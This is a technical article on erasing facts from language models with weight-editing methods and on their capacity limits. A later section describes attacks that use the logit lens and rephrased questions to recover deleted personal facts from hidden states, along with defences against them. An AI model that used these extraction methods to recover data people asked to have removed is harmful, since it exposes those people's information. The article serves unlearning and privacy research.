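| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 46.3% | 19.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 69.7% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
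| GPT-J, CounterFact | 50.6% | 26.2% | 14.9% |

LaW again did better than MEMIT throughout, but its deletion was much less complete when the questions were rephrased. On CounterFact, 28% of the correct answers to rephrased questions remained in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J, compared with at most 12% and 9% for the original wording. The raw scores of 12.7% and 14.9% are close to those for the original wording because the models answered only about half of the rephrased questions correctly before deletion.

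LaW's lead over MEMIT was also smaller on the rephrased CounterFact questions. In GPT-2 XL, LaW left 57% as many correct answers as MEMIT on the original questions and 65% as many on the rephrased ones. This would be expected if the keys at the end of the prompt tie the deletion to particular sentences, though the difference is small. Wang and colleagues don't report results on rephrased questions for Wiki-Latest, the list they designed the method for.

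### Dropping facts that are already gone

Some of LaW's advantage comes from a step Wang and colleagues call successive elimination, rather than from its objective. Before updating each layer, LaW drops the facts the model has already stopped answering from the set to be erased, so that the rest of the update targets those it still answers. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL with and without this step. The table shows the share of facts remaining.

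| List | MEMIT | LaW without elimination | LaW |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 4.6% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| CounterFact | 19.3% | 13.5% | 10.9% |
| Wiki-Latest | 29.7% | 24.0% | 19.3% |

Elimination accounts for about two-thirds of LaW's improvement over MEMIT on zsRE, a third on CounterFact and almost half on Wiki-Latest. It slightly reduced reasoning accuracy in most of the tests. MEMIT also edits one layer at a time, so it could skip facts in the same way. A fair test of the new objective would compare LaW with MEMIT plus elimination, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report the effect of making MEMIT's update 5% larger, which would use the same disturbance budget without any optimisation.

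Elimination also inflates the forgetting scores. LaW selects the facts that still need work by testing whether the model can answer their prompts, and the final evaluation uses much the same questions. MEMIT doesn't use this kind of feedback. The rephrased questions give a fairer comparison because neither method used them.

Elimination seems likely to do harm by the internal standard. Once the model stops answering "James Gobbo resides in", LaW leaves that fact out of its updates to the higher layers, so any part of the information stored there remains. The fact could even return, because later updates change the hidden states without targeting it. LaW could catch such returns by testing the full original list at every layer and putting any fact that had come back into the set to be erased.

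### Choosing the limit β

The limit controls how strongly LaW deletes facts. Wang and colleagues tried seven values on GPT-2 XL, of which four were proportional to MEMIT's disturbance, β₀, and three were fixed. The table shows the share of facts remaining.

| Limit | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05β₀ | 0.74% | 12.66% |
| 1.1β₀ | 0.50% | 10.91% |
| 1.2β₀ | 0.08% | 9.65% |
| 1.5β₀ | 0.00% | 6.55% |
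| 0.1 | 1.98% | 43.18% |
| 0.2 | 0.08% | 12.58% |
| 0.5 | 0.00% | 2.42% |

A looser limit always removed more facts and generally reduced reasoning ability more. With the fixed limit of 0.1, LaW left more than twice as many CounterFact facts in the model as plain MEMIT did. LaW starts from MEMIT's update, which must have exceeded that limit in at least some layers, so LaW had to shrink it.

A proportional limit avoids this by adjusting to each layer. On zsRE, limits of 1.2β₀ and 0.2 both left one fact undeleted, but average reasoning accuracy was 50.9% with the proportional limit and 47.8% with the fixed one. Wang and colleagues conclude that each layer needs its own value. This is good practical advice, but it also makes the amount of damage LaW accepts depend on MEMIT's settings. If a badly chosen λ makes MEMIT's update too large or too small, β₀ will be too large or too small as well.

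### A later alternative with a unique solution

LaW's difficulties come from maximising a change that has no natural stopping point. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, also penalise a model for retaining the old answer, but they do it with terms that reach a minimum. In the notation used here, with Vₑ for the values of a neutral target such as the end-of-text token, their objective is to minimise

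‖V_wᵀWK_w‖² + ‖WK_w − Vₑ‖² + ‖WK − V‖².

The last two terms come from MEMIT. The first term is zero when the new outputs for the washed keys are at right angles to the old values, and moving them further away brings no extra benefit. The method keeps a replacement target, so it doesn't attempt deletion in LaW's sense. Like MEMIT, it takes its keys at the last token of the subject.

For short lists, Lin and colleagues solve the problem in closed form by multiplying W₀ by a matrix that removes the directions of the old values from the layer's output. The matrix removes them for every input, including text unrelated to the deleted facts. Each independent value removes one direction, so a list with as many independent values as the hidden state has entries would reduce the layer's output to zero. The closed-form version therefore can't delete tens of thousands of facts.

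For longer lists they add an update to W₀, as MEMIT does, and restrict it to directions that ordinary text doesn't use. An exact formula exists, but for a hidden state of length d it requires inverting a matrix with d² rows, which is impractical, so they use gradient descent. Because the objective is convex, it should reach the same solution from any starting point, a guarantee that LaW lacks.

They tested this version by deleting 1,000 facts from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. The first three columns show the average probability of the original answer (lower is better), and the last shows accuracy on neighbouring facts (higher is better).

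| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact, rephrased | zsRE | CounterFact neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.1% | 19.6% | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| MEMIT | 13.8% | 14.5% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4% | 10.2% | 27.7% | 15.7% |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0% | 5.1% | 25.3% | 12.4% |

ZeroUnlearn's results suggest that a well-behaved objective doesn't guarantee thorough deletion. On CounterFact, it completely removed the answers to prompts in their original wording, but about a quarter of the answers' probability remained when the prompts were rephrased, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 40%. It hardly worked on zsRE, where the original answers kept three-quarters of their probability.

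These figures can't be used to rank ZeroUnlearn against LaW, because the models and measures differ and Lin and colleagues did not test LaW. Li and colleagues also left it out when they tested five editing methods for unlearning. None of the work discussed here independently repeats LaW's experiments or applies the method to a model newer than GPT-J.

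## How many facts one update can hold

The least-squares formula accepts any number of facts, but the matrix it changes has a fixed size. In GPT-2 XL, W_out maps a key with 6,400 entries to a value with 1,600. The outputs for 6,400 linearly independent keys determine the whole matrix, because every other key is a weighted sum of those keys and its output is the same weighted sum of their outputs. An editor can therefore choose at most 6,400 outputs freely. GPT-2 XL can reproduce 26,896 of the Wiki-Latest facts, or 4.2 per key dimension. GPT-J can reproduce 40,182 and has keys with 16,384 entries, or 2.5 facts per dimension.

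If keys have two entries and an edit sets the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) to zero, the output for a third fact with key (0.6, 0.8) must also become zero, whether or not that fact was on the list to erase.

### How much of the change is a fact's own

Least squares handles the surplus by compromise. MEMIT's update changes the outputs for the edited keys by RG, where R holds the gaps between targets and current outputs, and

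G = Kₑᵀ(C + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹Kₑ.

The i-th diagonal entry of G is the share of fact i's gap that its own entry in the list closes. Any other change to fact i comes from the other entries and may help or hinder. The diagonal of G can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so the average share for Wiki-Latest is at most 24% in GPT-2 XL (6,400/26,896) and 41% in GPT-J. This bound follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on λ. For the 10,000 facts that Meng and colleagues inserted into GPT-J, the bound is 100%, so the number of dimensions alone didn't prevent them from setting every fact independently.

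This count is less strict for deletion. If every fact has the same replacement, the contributions from other facts probably push in a useful direction. MEMIT removed about 18,900 Wiki-Latest facts from GPT-2 XL, almost three times the number of dimensions. It also edits several layers. GPT-J's six edited layers have a total of 98,304 key dimensions, more than twice the number of facts. Deletion also doesn't require an exact output vector, because any output that keeps "Toorak" from being the top prediction is enough.

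In other respects, the number of key dimensions overestimates how many facts an update can hold, because the model's existing knowledge occupies the same dimensions. MEMIT failed to erase 19% of 3,680 CounterFact facts from GPT-2 XL, even though the model's keys have 6,400 dimensions. Key length sets an upper limit on how many facts an update can control independently, but it doesn't predict how many edits will work.

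### One batch or a long sequence

Privacy requests arrive over months, so a developer may need to run many small updates one after another. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested the extreme case of one fact per update by writing false CounterFact answers into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time.

With ROME, the models deteriorated in two phases. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and did worse on neighbouring facts. Then, after somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single update made the model lose nearly all its earlier edits, stop taking new ones and fail at ordinary language tasks. Some facts caused this collapse even when they were the first edit to a fresh model. Updates for these facts moved the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal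 updates did.

MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, and no single edit could disable the model. But on GPT-J it also reached the catastrophic phase, after about 1,400 edits. If the edits are deletions, losing one could bring back the erased answer.

The algebra doesn't make this decline inevitable. Suppose that after each batch the editor adds that batch's keys to the protected ones, replacing C with C + KₑKₑᵀ. If keys and target values stayed fixed, the last batch would leave the same matrix as a single joint update, a standard result for recursive least squares. In a real model both change, because editing layer 3 changes the keys at layer 4, and gradient descent has to find each new target value in a model that earlier edits have altered. If the editor also leaves the earlier keys out of C, nothing protects the earlier edits.

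Studies disagree about the best batch size. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) reports that, for single-layer edits to Llama 3, one batch of 4,096 facts was the least effective at inserting the new answers and a sequence of batches of 1,024 was the most effective, though larger batches did less harm to neighbouring facts. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that MEMIT on Llama 3 8B did best with all the requests in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches shrank. Editing only one layer may explain part of the difference, since one layer can hold fewer edits than several.

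For a one-off deletion spread over several layers, a joint update seems the better default. If requests keep arriving, a developer could return to the original weights each time and run one joint update over the whole list so far. This avoids accumulated damage but requires keeping a copy of the model that still contains everything people have asked to remove.

There is some evidence about removing facts in sequence, though on a tiny scale. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), accuracy on the first of five removed facts was 54.2% after its own removal and 27.2% after the fifth. The paper concludes that unlearning is inherently more disruptive than editing. But lower accuracy on a removed fact is the intended result, so the damage is the drop in performance on related questions.

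### Null-space protection

MEMIT allows an update to disturb old knowledge if the gain on the edited facts is large enough. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts the update to directions that should not affect old knowledge.

1. Estimate KKᵀ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, as in MEMIT.

2. Compute its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each one measures how strongly ordinary keys use that direction.

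3. Keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix Û, and form the projector P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P leaves only the part that lies in these free directions.

4. Use ΔP as the weight change instead of Δ.

If the free directions were entirely unused, PK would be zero and (W₀ + ΔP)K would equal W₀K, so the outputs for the protected keys wouldn't change however large Δ was. The term that protects old knowledge can then drop out of the objective, which becomes

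‖(W + ΔP)Kₑ − Vₑ‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

W is the current matrix, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so the last term discourages the update from undoing them. The solution is

ΔP = RKₑᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KₑKₑᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The projector depends only on the model and the text sample, so one calculation serves for all later edits.

Fang and colleagues prove that protected outputs stay the same, but the proof assumes an exact null space and covers only the sampled keys. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely zero, which is why the method needs the cut-off. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT. A key that resembles an edited key will usually share some of its free directions.

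Deleting a fact is harder in one way than adding an unfamiliar one, because the model already knows the fact and the covariance includes that knowledge. If the Wikipedia sample included an article on James Gobbo, his key would be among the protected ones. Even without the article, P removes whatever part of his key ordinary text also uses. If nothing is left, AlphaEdit can't change the output for that key. An editor could check this in advance by comparing the length of Pk with the length of k for each fact.

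### When the free space fills up

If P leaves f free directions, AlphaEdit can use only those f dimensions instead of the full key length. Each edit with an independent key takes up one more of them. Once the earlier keys span the whole free space, a new edit can succeed only by disturbing an earlier one. The objective penalises this disturbance but does not forbid it, so new and earlier edits should interfere with each other increasingly, rather than editing failing all at once.

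Suresh and Hariharan (2026) looked for this limit in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed the original success rates at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often the new CounterFact answer was more likely than the old one, so 50% is roughly chance.

| Model | Key length | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
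| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

They suggest that the null space may have become saturated by 5,000 edits, but the table fits that explanation badly. GPT-J recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits, which can't have freed any space. All four models also fell to chance at the same number of edits, although their keys differ in length by a factor of 2.5. GPT-J's scores on general language tasks declined only gradually, which would be odd for a model whose edits and fluency had both collapsed.

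Suresh and Hariharan do not determine whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an evaluation artifact. Their edited models also produced incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits, and they did not resolve the problem. The safest reading is that AlphaEdit works for 2,000 to 3,000 edits in these models and that its limit beyond that is unknown.

The update formula does not hold for some newer architectures. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, reached only 45% at 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a normalisation step after the MLP, which rescales the layer's output, so a change to W_out no longer adds to the hidden state as the formula assumes.

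### Removing directions from the output

AlphaEdit's projector acts on the keys, while the projector in the closed-form version of ZeroUnlearn acts on the other side of the matrix and restricts what the layer can output. The three terms in ZeroUnlearn's objective push outputs to be at right angles to the old values, close to a neutral target, and unchanged for ordinary text.

Lin and colleagues make the update multiplicative, which means that the new matrix has the form DW₀. Let d be the length of the hidden state, and let the columns of U be r perpendicular unit vectors that span the old values of n facts. The projector

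Π = I − UUᵀ

removes those r directions and has rank d − r. If the n values are independent, this is d − n. Building Π into D makes the first term of the objective exactly zero. The solution for the other two terms, with a small penalty on the size of the change, is

D = Π(A + W₀)W₀ᵀ[W₀(B + I)W₀ᵀ]⁻¹,

where A = VₑK_wᵀ + VKᵀ and B = K_wK_wᵀ + KKᵀ. With an empty forget set, the formula gives D = I, and the matrix stays as it was.

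The design suits only short lists. One reason is that D also removes the same directions from the outputs for ordinary text. Another reason is that D acts on outputs, so it can't separate facts that already have the same output. If Gobbo and another resident of Toorak have nearly the same value at this layer, any D that changes one will change the other.

In Llama 3.2 3B, d is 3,072, so erasing 1,000 independent facts removes about a third of the layer's output directions. In GPT-2 XL, d is 1,600. Erasing all 26,896 Wiki-Latest facts that the model has learned would require almost 17 times that many directions if the facts were independent.

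Lin and colleagues applied the closed-form update to lists of facts of different lengths, editing three layers of Llama 3.2 3B. The first, second and fourth columns of results show the average probability of the erased answer, and the third and fifth show accuracy on other facts.

| Facts deleted | CounterFact | CounterFact, rephrased | CounterFact neighbours | zsRE | zsRE, unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
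| None | 22.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 7.0% | 20.6% | 24.8% | 28.5% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 4.6% | 14.9% | 27.9% | 27.7% |
| 200 | 0.9% | 5.9% | 13.3% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 8.5% | 12.2% | 20.7% | 20.5% |

On CounterFact, the longest list had the least complete deletion and the lowest accuracy on neighbours, as one would expect from a method nearing its capacity. On zsRE, the longest list seems to have the most complete deletion, but much of the apparent forgetting was general damage, since accuracy on unrelated facts fell by 31% while the erased answers lost 39% of their probability.

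The model still worked, which is mildly surprising given how many directions it may have lost. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 12.9 to between 14 and 14.5. One reason may be that the hidden state carries information past the edited layers, so a loss in three MLP outputs needn't break the model. Similar facts may also have overlapping values, in which case fewer directions matter than there are facts.

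The closed-form update worked less well on another benchmark, RWKU, which tests the unlearning of real-world knowledge. It lowered the probability of the answers it was meant to erase only from about 39% to between 34% and 36%.

The gradient-descent version for longer lists keeps its update within AlphaEdit's free directions. With 1,000 facts in Llama 3.2 3B, it erased the CounterFact answers but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts, and it had little effect on zsRE. The pattern was the same in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, where the CounterFact answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, accuracy on neighbouring facts from 23.4% to 13.3%, and the zsRE answers from 40.7% to 31.4%.

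### The exact solution is cheaper than it looks

Lin and colleagues use gradient descent because they estimate that computing the exact solution takes O(d⁶) operations, so doubling d would multiply the work by 64. That estimate appears far too high. The following derivation is not in their paper, but it uses only their equation and standard linear algebra.

Write the update as XP, where P is the projector onto the free key directions. The best X satisfies

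QXH + XP = Z,

with Q = V_wV_wᵀ + I, H = PK_wK_wᵀP and Z = VₑK_wᵀP − QW₀K_wK_wᵀP. Lin and colleagues stack the entries of X into one long vector and invert the matrix that acts on it. In Llama 3.2 3B, X has 3,072 × 8,192 entries, or about 25 million. The matrix to invert would have 25 million rows and take up about 2.5 petabytes.

But Q and H are both symmetric, so each has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Let the columns of E be the eigenvectors of Q, with eigenvalues qᵢ, and the columns of S those of H, with eigenvalues hⱼ. Since H already contains P on both sides, one can choose S so that each column lies either entirely in the free directions or entirely outside them. Now multiply the equation by Eᵀ on the left and S on the right. With Y = EᵀXS and Ẑ = EᵀZS, it separates into one small equation per entry, and in the free columns

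Yᵢⱼ = Ẑᵢⱼ / (1 + qᵢhⱼ).

In the other columns both sides of the equation are zero, so one can set Yᵢⱼ to zero. The weight change is then EYSᵀ.

The computation consists of two eigenvalue problems and a few matrix multiplications, and its running time grows with the cube of the matrix size. AlphaEdit already solves an eigenvalue problem as large as the bigger of the two. The derivation also shows a minor error in the published formula. The very large matrix has no inverse if P protects any direction, because the equation doesn't constrain the protected columns of X. The error is harmless because those columns don't affect the update.

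ZeroUnlearn's solution reduces to AlphaEdit's update for a first batch without the term that pushes outputs away from the old values, because every qᵢ then equals 1. That term makes qᵢ larger along the old values, so the update removes those components more thoroughly.

An exact solution would remove doubts about convergence, and it would make longer lists practical because the matrices don't grow with the number of facts. It wouldn't improve the 1,000-fact results if gradient descent had already converged, as it should for a convex problem. Extracting the keys and target values would still take time. Lin and colleagues needed 3.4 to 3.8 hours for 1,000 facts with the short-list version, nearly all of it for extracting keys and values and editing layer by layer. At that rate, 40,182 facts would take about six days.

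### Two million insertions

The largest edit counts come from lifelong editing methods, which apply a very long sequence of small batches. *HiEdit* (2026) reports 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with a method that learns to choose different layers for different facts. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 2 million edits.

UltraEdit doesn't search for a target value for each fact. It takes the hidden state h at the position of the answer and the gradient of the loss there, which indicates how the layer's output should change. Running averages over all edits so far rescale both, and the rescaled gradients become the desired changes V. The update, in UltraEdit's row notation, is

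(HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV,

where the rows of H are the hidden states. The identity matrix stands where MEMIT has the key covariance. Gu and colleagues argue that the rescaling makes the covariance close to the identity, so that the two are equivalent. The argument is loose, because rescaling each entry separately doesn't remove the correlations between entries, and H contains the hidden states from before the rescaling.

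The facts came from Wikidata, a public database of triples. After 2 million edits in batches of 100, four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters scored between 81% and 83% on the edited questions and between 76% and 79% on paraphrases. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) introduces StableEdit, a successor to UltraEdit, and tests it at the same scale. On a separate set of 500,000 edits, StableEdit did better than UltraEdit in all three models tested.

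Two million facts is about 140 for each key dimension in Llama 3 8B. The scores don't contradict the dimension count, because a correct answer only has to rank above competing answers. But they may overstate how many separate facts the weights gained. The edits inserted true answers, some of which the models probably already knew. Scores on unrelated questions were also 9 to 12 percentage points higher after 2 million edits than after 20,000. Learning how the benchmark phrases its questions and answers could have that effect, but storing facts about other subjects shouldn't. Gu and colleagues tested the models' general abilities after 20,000 edits but not after 2 million.

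None of the experiments described here used these lifelong methods for deletion. The table compares the largest lists for each task.

| Method | Task | Facts | How applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | insertion | 10,000 | one joint update |
| AlphaEdit | insertion | 10,000 | sequence |
| HiEdit | insertion | 20,000 | sequence |
| UltraEdit, StableEdit | insertion | 2,000,000 | sequence |
| ZeroUnlearn, gradient version | deletion | 1,000 | one joint update |
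| MEMIT, LaW | deletion | 40,182 | one joint update |

UltraEdit's formula allows the answer to be a refusal or the end-of-text token. The insertion success rate is impressive, but it would be poor for deletion. If 2 million deletions succeeded as often as these insertions did, between 330,000 and 390,000 facts would remain.

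## Testing whether hidden states and rephrased questions still reveal the facts

Success rates for mass edits are based on the model's answers to the listed questions, usually worded as listed. Patil and colleagues measured how often they could still recover facts deleted with ROME or MEMIT by rephrasing the question or examining the model's hidden states.

### How many guesses count as a leak?

Patil and colleagues let an attack return a set of B candidate answers and count it as successful if the right answer is in the set. They call B the attack budget. For N deleted facts with answers yᵢ and candidate sets Cᵢ, the success rate is

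(1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Earlier work had required the attack to get the answer in one attempt. Patil and colleagues consider that too lenient towards the deletion, and they describe three situations in which a longer list does harm:

- The attacker can check the candidates, like someone trying passwords on an account.
- The attacker can act on all the candidates at once, for example by harassing a person through every email address on the list.
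- The person whose data it is, or a regulator, already knows the answer and wants to be sure that no method produces it in a short list.

The right value of B depends on the situation. A list of 20 candidate passwords is of limited use if the account locks after three wrong attempts, but a harasser with 20 candidate email addresses can write to all of them with almost no extra effort. A data owner could reasonably object to their information appearing in any list short enough to read.

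The situations also differ in the attacker's access. A white-box test needs the weights and hidden states, which anyone can get for an openly released model, while a black-box test needs only the outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* adds a grey-box level for attackers who know the model's family or that its developer has applied unlearning. It places the extraction of memorised personal information at that level and notes that most published evaluations assume black-box access.

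### Three ways to look for a deleted answer

Two of the tests use the logit lens. At the end of a forward pass, a language model multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state h at an earlier layer l:

Dˡ = softmax(Uhˡ).

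The result is a ranking of possible next tokens at that layer. This ranking is meaningful because each layer adds to the same running sum, so the intermediate states use roughly the same coordinates as the final one.

The head projection attack collects the highest-ranked tokens from several layers. For GPT-J, Patil and colleagues took the top four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21, which makes 20 candidates. (A token that appears at several layers uses up several places, so the list often contains fewer than 20 different words.)

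The probability delta attack uses changes in token probabilities between layers. Patil and colleagues noticed that a deleted answer often rises through the ranking in the middle layers, then drops out of the top ranks before the end. For GPT-J, the attack selects the two tokens whose probability rises most at each of ten layers.

The input rephrasing attack uses only the edited model's outputs. A separate paraphrasing model rewords the question four times, and the attacker samples five answers to each version.

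Patil and colleagues used 100 separate facts to choose the layers and the number of candidates per layer. This gives the attacker some help, but anyone with the original model could delete facts of their own and tune the attack on those. The help with rephrasing is harder to justify. Patil and colleagues gave the paraphrasing model the complete sentence, including the answer, kept only the paraphrases that ended in the answer, and then cut the answer off. An attacker who doesn't know the answer can't filter paraphrases this way, so the black-box rates may be somewhat high for outsiders, though they are fair for a data owner who knows the answer.

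### How often the tests succeeded

Patil and colleagues ran their main experiments on 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. GPT-J knew each fact, and the right answer was a single token with a probability of at least 2% before deletion. The researchers deleted one fact at a time, with ROME at layer 6 or with MEMIT at layers 5 to 7.

ROME edits with the word "dummy" as the target looked successful by the usual measure, with an average rewrite score of 99.6%. But with 20 guesses allowed (B = 20) on CounterFact, the head projection attack recovered 37% of the answers, the probability delta attack 38% and the rephrasing attack 29%. The probability delta attack recovered 18% with a single guess. Allowing more than 20 guesses hardly helped.

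MEMIT leaked much more. With the same target, the head projection attack recovered 67% of the CounterFact answers and 89% of the zsRE answers.

Patil and colleagues don't report how the attacks do on an unedited model, but one of their failed defences can serve as a baseline. They tried to delete facts by fine-tuning with a maximum-uncertainty objective, but this left the answers' probabilities unchanged (a rewrite score of 0.00). On those CounterFact facts, the head projection attack succeeded 99% of the time, the probability delta attack 97% and the rephrasing attack 76%. So ROME with "dummy" removed most of what the attacks could find, but a bit more than a third of it remained, both in the hidden states and under rephrasing.

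Deleting one fact at a time is close to the easiest case for an editing method, since no other edit changes the same matrix. MEMIT stopped GPT-J from answering about 30,000 of the Wiki-Latest facts. If the hidden states revealed two-thirds of those, as they did for single CounterFact deletions with MEMIT, an attacker could still recover about 20,000 answers within 20 guesses each. This estimate is rough because the target was different and most Wiki-Latest answers are longer than one token. LaW's white-box leakage is unknown.

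### Which replacement leaks least?

The table compares the replacement targets on GPT-J. Each cell gives the success rate of the head projection attack, then that of the rephrasing attack, both in per cent with B = 20. Lower is better. The last three rows are objectives that Patil and colleagues designed as defences.

| Target | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
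| False answer | 99 / 20 | 99 / 36 | 21 / 10 | 90 / 33 |
| "Dummy" | 37 / 29 | 67 / 49 | 37 / 13 | 89 / 29 |
| Less of the true answer | 22 / 23 | 39 / 34 | 41 / 16 | 43 / 22 |
| Less of the true answer, also on paraphrases | 56 / 29 | 56 / 42 | 85 / 29 | 46 / 28 |
| True answer below the top k at many layers | 4 / 28 | 19 / 43 | 31 / 19 | 54 / 28 |
| Maximum uncertainty at many layers | 2 / 28 | 34 / 51 | 3 / 19 | 40 / 30 |

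On CounterFact, editing the model to give false answers was the least effective way to remove the original answers from the hidden states. With both editing methods, they could be recovered in more than 98% of cases, about as often as from an unedited model. But with ROME, false answers also leaked the least to rephrased questions on both datasets, so someone who tested only the outputs would choose the target that gives the least protection against a person with access to the weights.

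Changing the target from "dummy" to "I don't know" also made the attacks more successful. On CounterFact with ROME, the head projection attack's success rate rose from 37% to 55%, and the rephrasing attack's rose from 29% to 33%. This is a drawback of refusal targets, which otherwise seem best for chat models.

Lowering the probability of the true answer did better than "dummy" in most of the tests, but it did more damage. A single ROME deletion lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 8.7 percentage points with this approach, compared with 3.8 with "dummy".

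### Why the output changes but the trace remains

A token can have almost no probability and still rank near the top. Suppose an edit makes the final logit of "dummy" 10 higher than that of the correct answer, "Toorak". The softmax then gives "dummy" about 22,000 times the probability of "Toorak", but "Toorak" may still rank second. In that case, the edit has added a strong signal for "dummy" without removing the signal for "Toorak".

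The usual editing objective doesn't require removing the original answer from the hidden states. When MEMIT or ROME searches for a target value, it checks only whether the model's final output favors the replacement. The middle layers can still accumulate evidence for "Toorak", as long as later layers outweigh it. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit can override what other layers contribute.

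It may also explain the result for false answers. To change "Toorak" to "Geelong", the model can still treat the question as being about places in Victoria and swap the top two candidates. "Dummy" isn't a place, so producing it probably disturbs the hidden states more. However, the low figure for ROME on zsRE shows that false answers don't always leave the original answer so easy to recover.

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that bring back an old answer after an edit. They edited new answers into Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, then put text about the old answer, such as its Wikipedia summary, before the question. For example, a model edited to name a new US president reverted to Joe Biden when the prompt first asked whether Biden was the president.

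The new answer ranked ahead of the old one throughout the early layers at the last token of the subject's name, where the edit acts. Attention heads, which are parallel units that copy information between tokens, brought the old answer back in later layers. When Xie and colleagues switched off the heads that pushed a MEMIT-edited Llama 3 most strongly towards the old answer, that answer's average probability fell from 57% to 37%. MEMIT changes only MLP matrices in earlier layers, so it leaves these heads unchanged.

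A simpler explanation for part of this may be that the heads were copying the old answer from the prompts, which contained or described it, instead of retrieving it from the weights. The same problem limits what the headline failure rates show about extraction, because an attacker who has to put the answer into the prompt already has it. When a Wikipedia summary came before the question, the old answer returned in 73% of cases for AlphaEdit and 53% for MEMIT, even though both had produced the new answer every time without the summary. These figures also don't estimate how often edits fail, because Xie and colleagues built the dataset from cases in which ROME, MEMIT or another editor had already failed.

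### Defending the hidden states

For GPT-J, Patil and colleagues applied the top-k and maximum-uncertainty objectives at layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28, which include every layer used in the head projection attack.

With ROME, the maximum-uncertainty objective reduced the success rate of both white-box attacks to between 2% and 3% on both datasets. It also reduced accuracy on neighbouring CounterFact facts by 6.3 percentage points, which was a larger drop than "dummy" caused but a smaller one than lowering the true answer's probability at the output alone.

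With MEMIT, the same objective left white-box leakage at 34% to 40%. Patil and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Spreading an update over several layers may make a model easier to attack, or MEMIT's edits may just be weaker, since they had lower rewrite scores and did less damage to other facts. Weaker edits at the output can't be the whole explanation, because in GPT-2 XL, MEMIT with an empty target had a slightly higher rewrite score than ROME (99.95% versus 99.73%), yet the head projection attack recovered 87% of the answers after MEMIT and 28% after ROME. This is a problem for mass deletion because MEMIT, unlike ROME, scales to many edits.

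A defence against one attack may fail against another. On zsRE with ROME, when the defence kept the answer out of the top k, the head projection attack succeeded 31% of the time, but the probability delta attack succeeded 57% of the time. The maximum-uncertainty objective worked against both attacks on GPT-J, but on GPT-2 XL the head projection attack succeeded 6% of the time and the probability delta attack 41%.

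Neither white-box defence helped against rephrased questions. The maximum-uncertainty objective with ROME left 28% of CounterFact answers recoverable by rephrasing, about the same as "dummy". On Llama 2 7B, where ROME worked less well in general, 3% of answers were recoverable by head projection and 53% by rephrasing.

Patil and colleagues tried to prevent leakage through paraphrases by lowering the true answer's probability on five rewordings as well as on the original prompt. The defence worked only when the attacker used exactly those five rewordings. On CounterFact with ROME, adding them to the edit increased leakage through new paraphrases from 23% to 29% and leakage in the hidden states from 22% to 56%. More aggressive edits reduced the paraphrase leakage but also cut accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

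A low success rate can also mean that the attack was weak. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives an example from a different family of methods, which unlearn by steering hidden states. An attack that uses gradients to search for revealing prompts is likely to get uninformative gradients from such a model, because unlearning has distorted the hidden states the attack relies on. Attacks that changed the weights still recovered much of the knowledge.

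### Would 20 guesses find the answer anyway?

Many CounterFact answers are countries, cities or languages. If asked for a person's mother tongue, someone who has never seen the model could list 20 common languages, and the list would often include the right one. Part of the 38% might therefore be correct guesses that no deletion could prevent.

The fair comparison is with a model that never saw the fact in training. Suppose such a model gives up the right answer at a rate b. If the edited model gives it up at a rate s, and guessing would succeed equally often on every fact, the share of facts that the edit actually left exposed is about

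(s − b) / (1 − b).

With s = 38%, the exposed share would fall to 22.5% if the baseline were 20%, and to 11% if it were 30%. Patil and colleagues don't report a baseline, so it's unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

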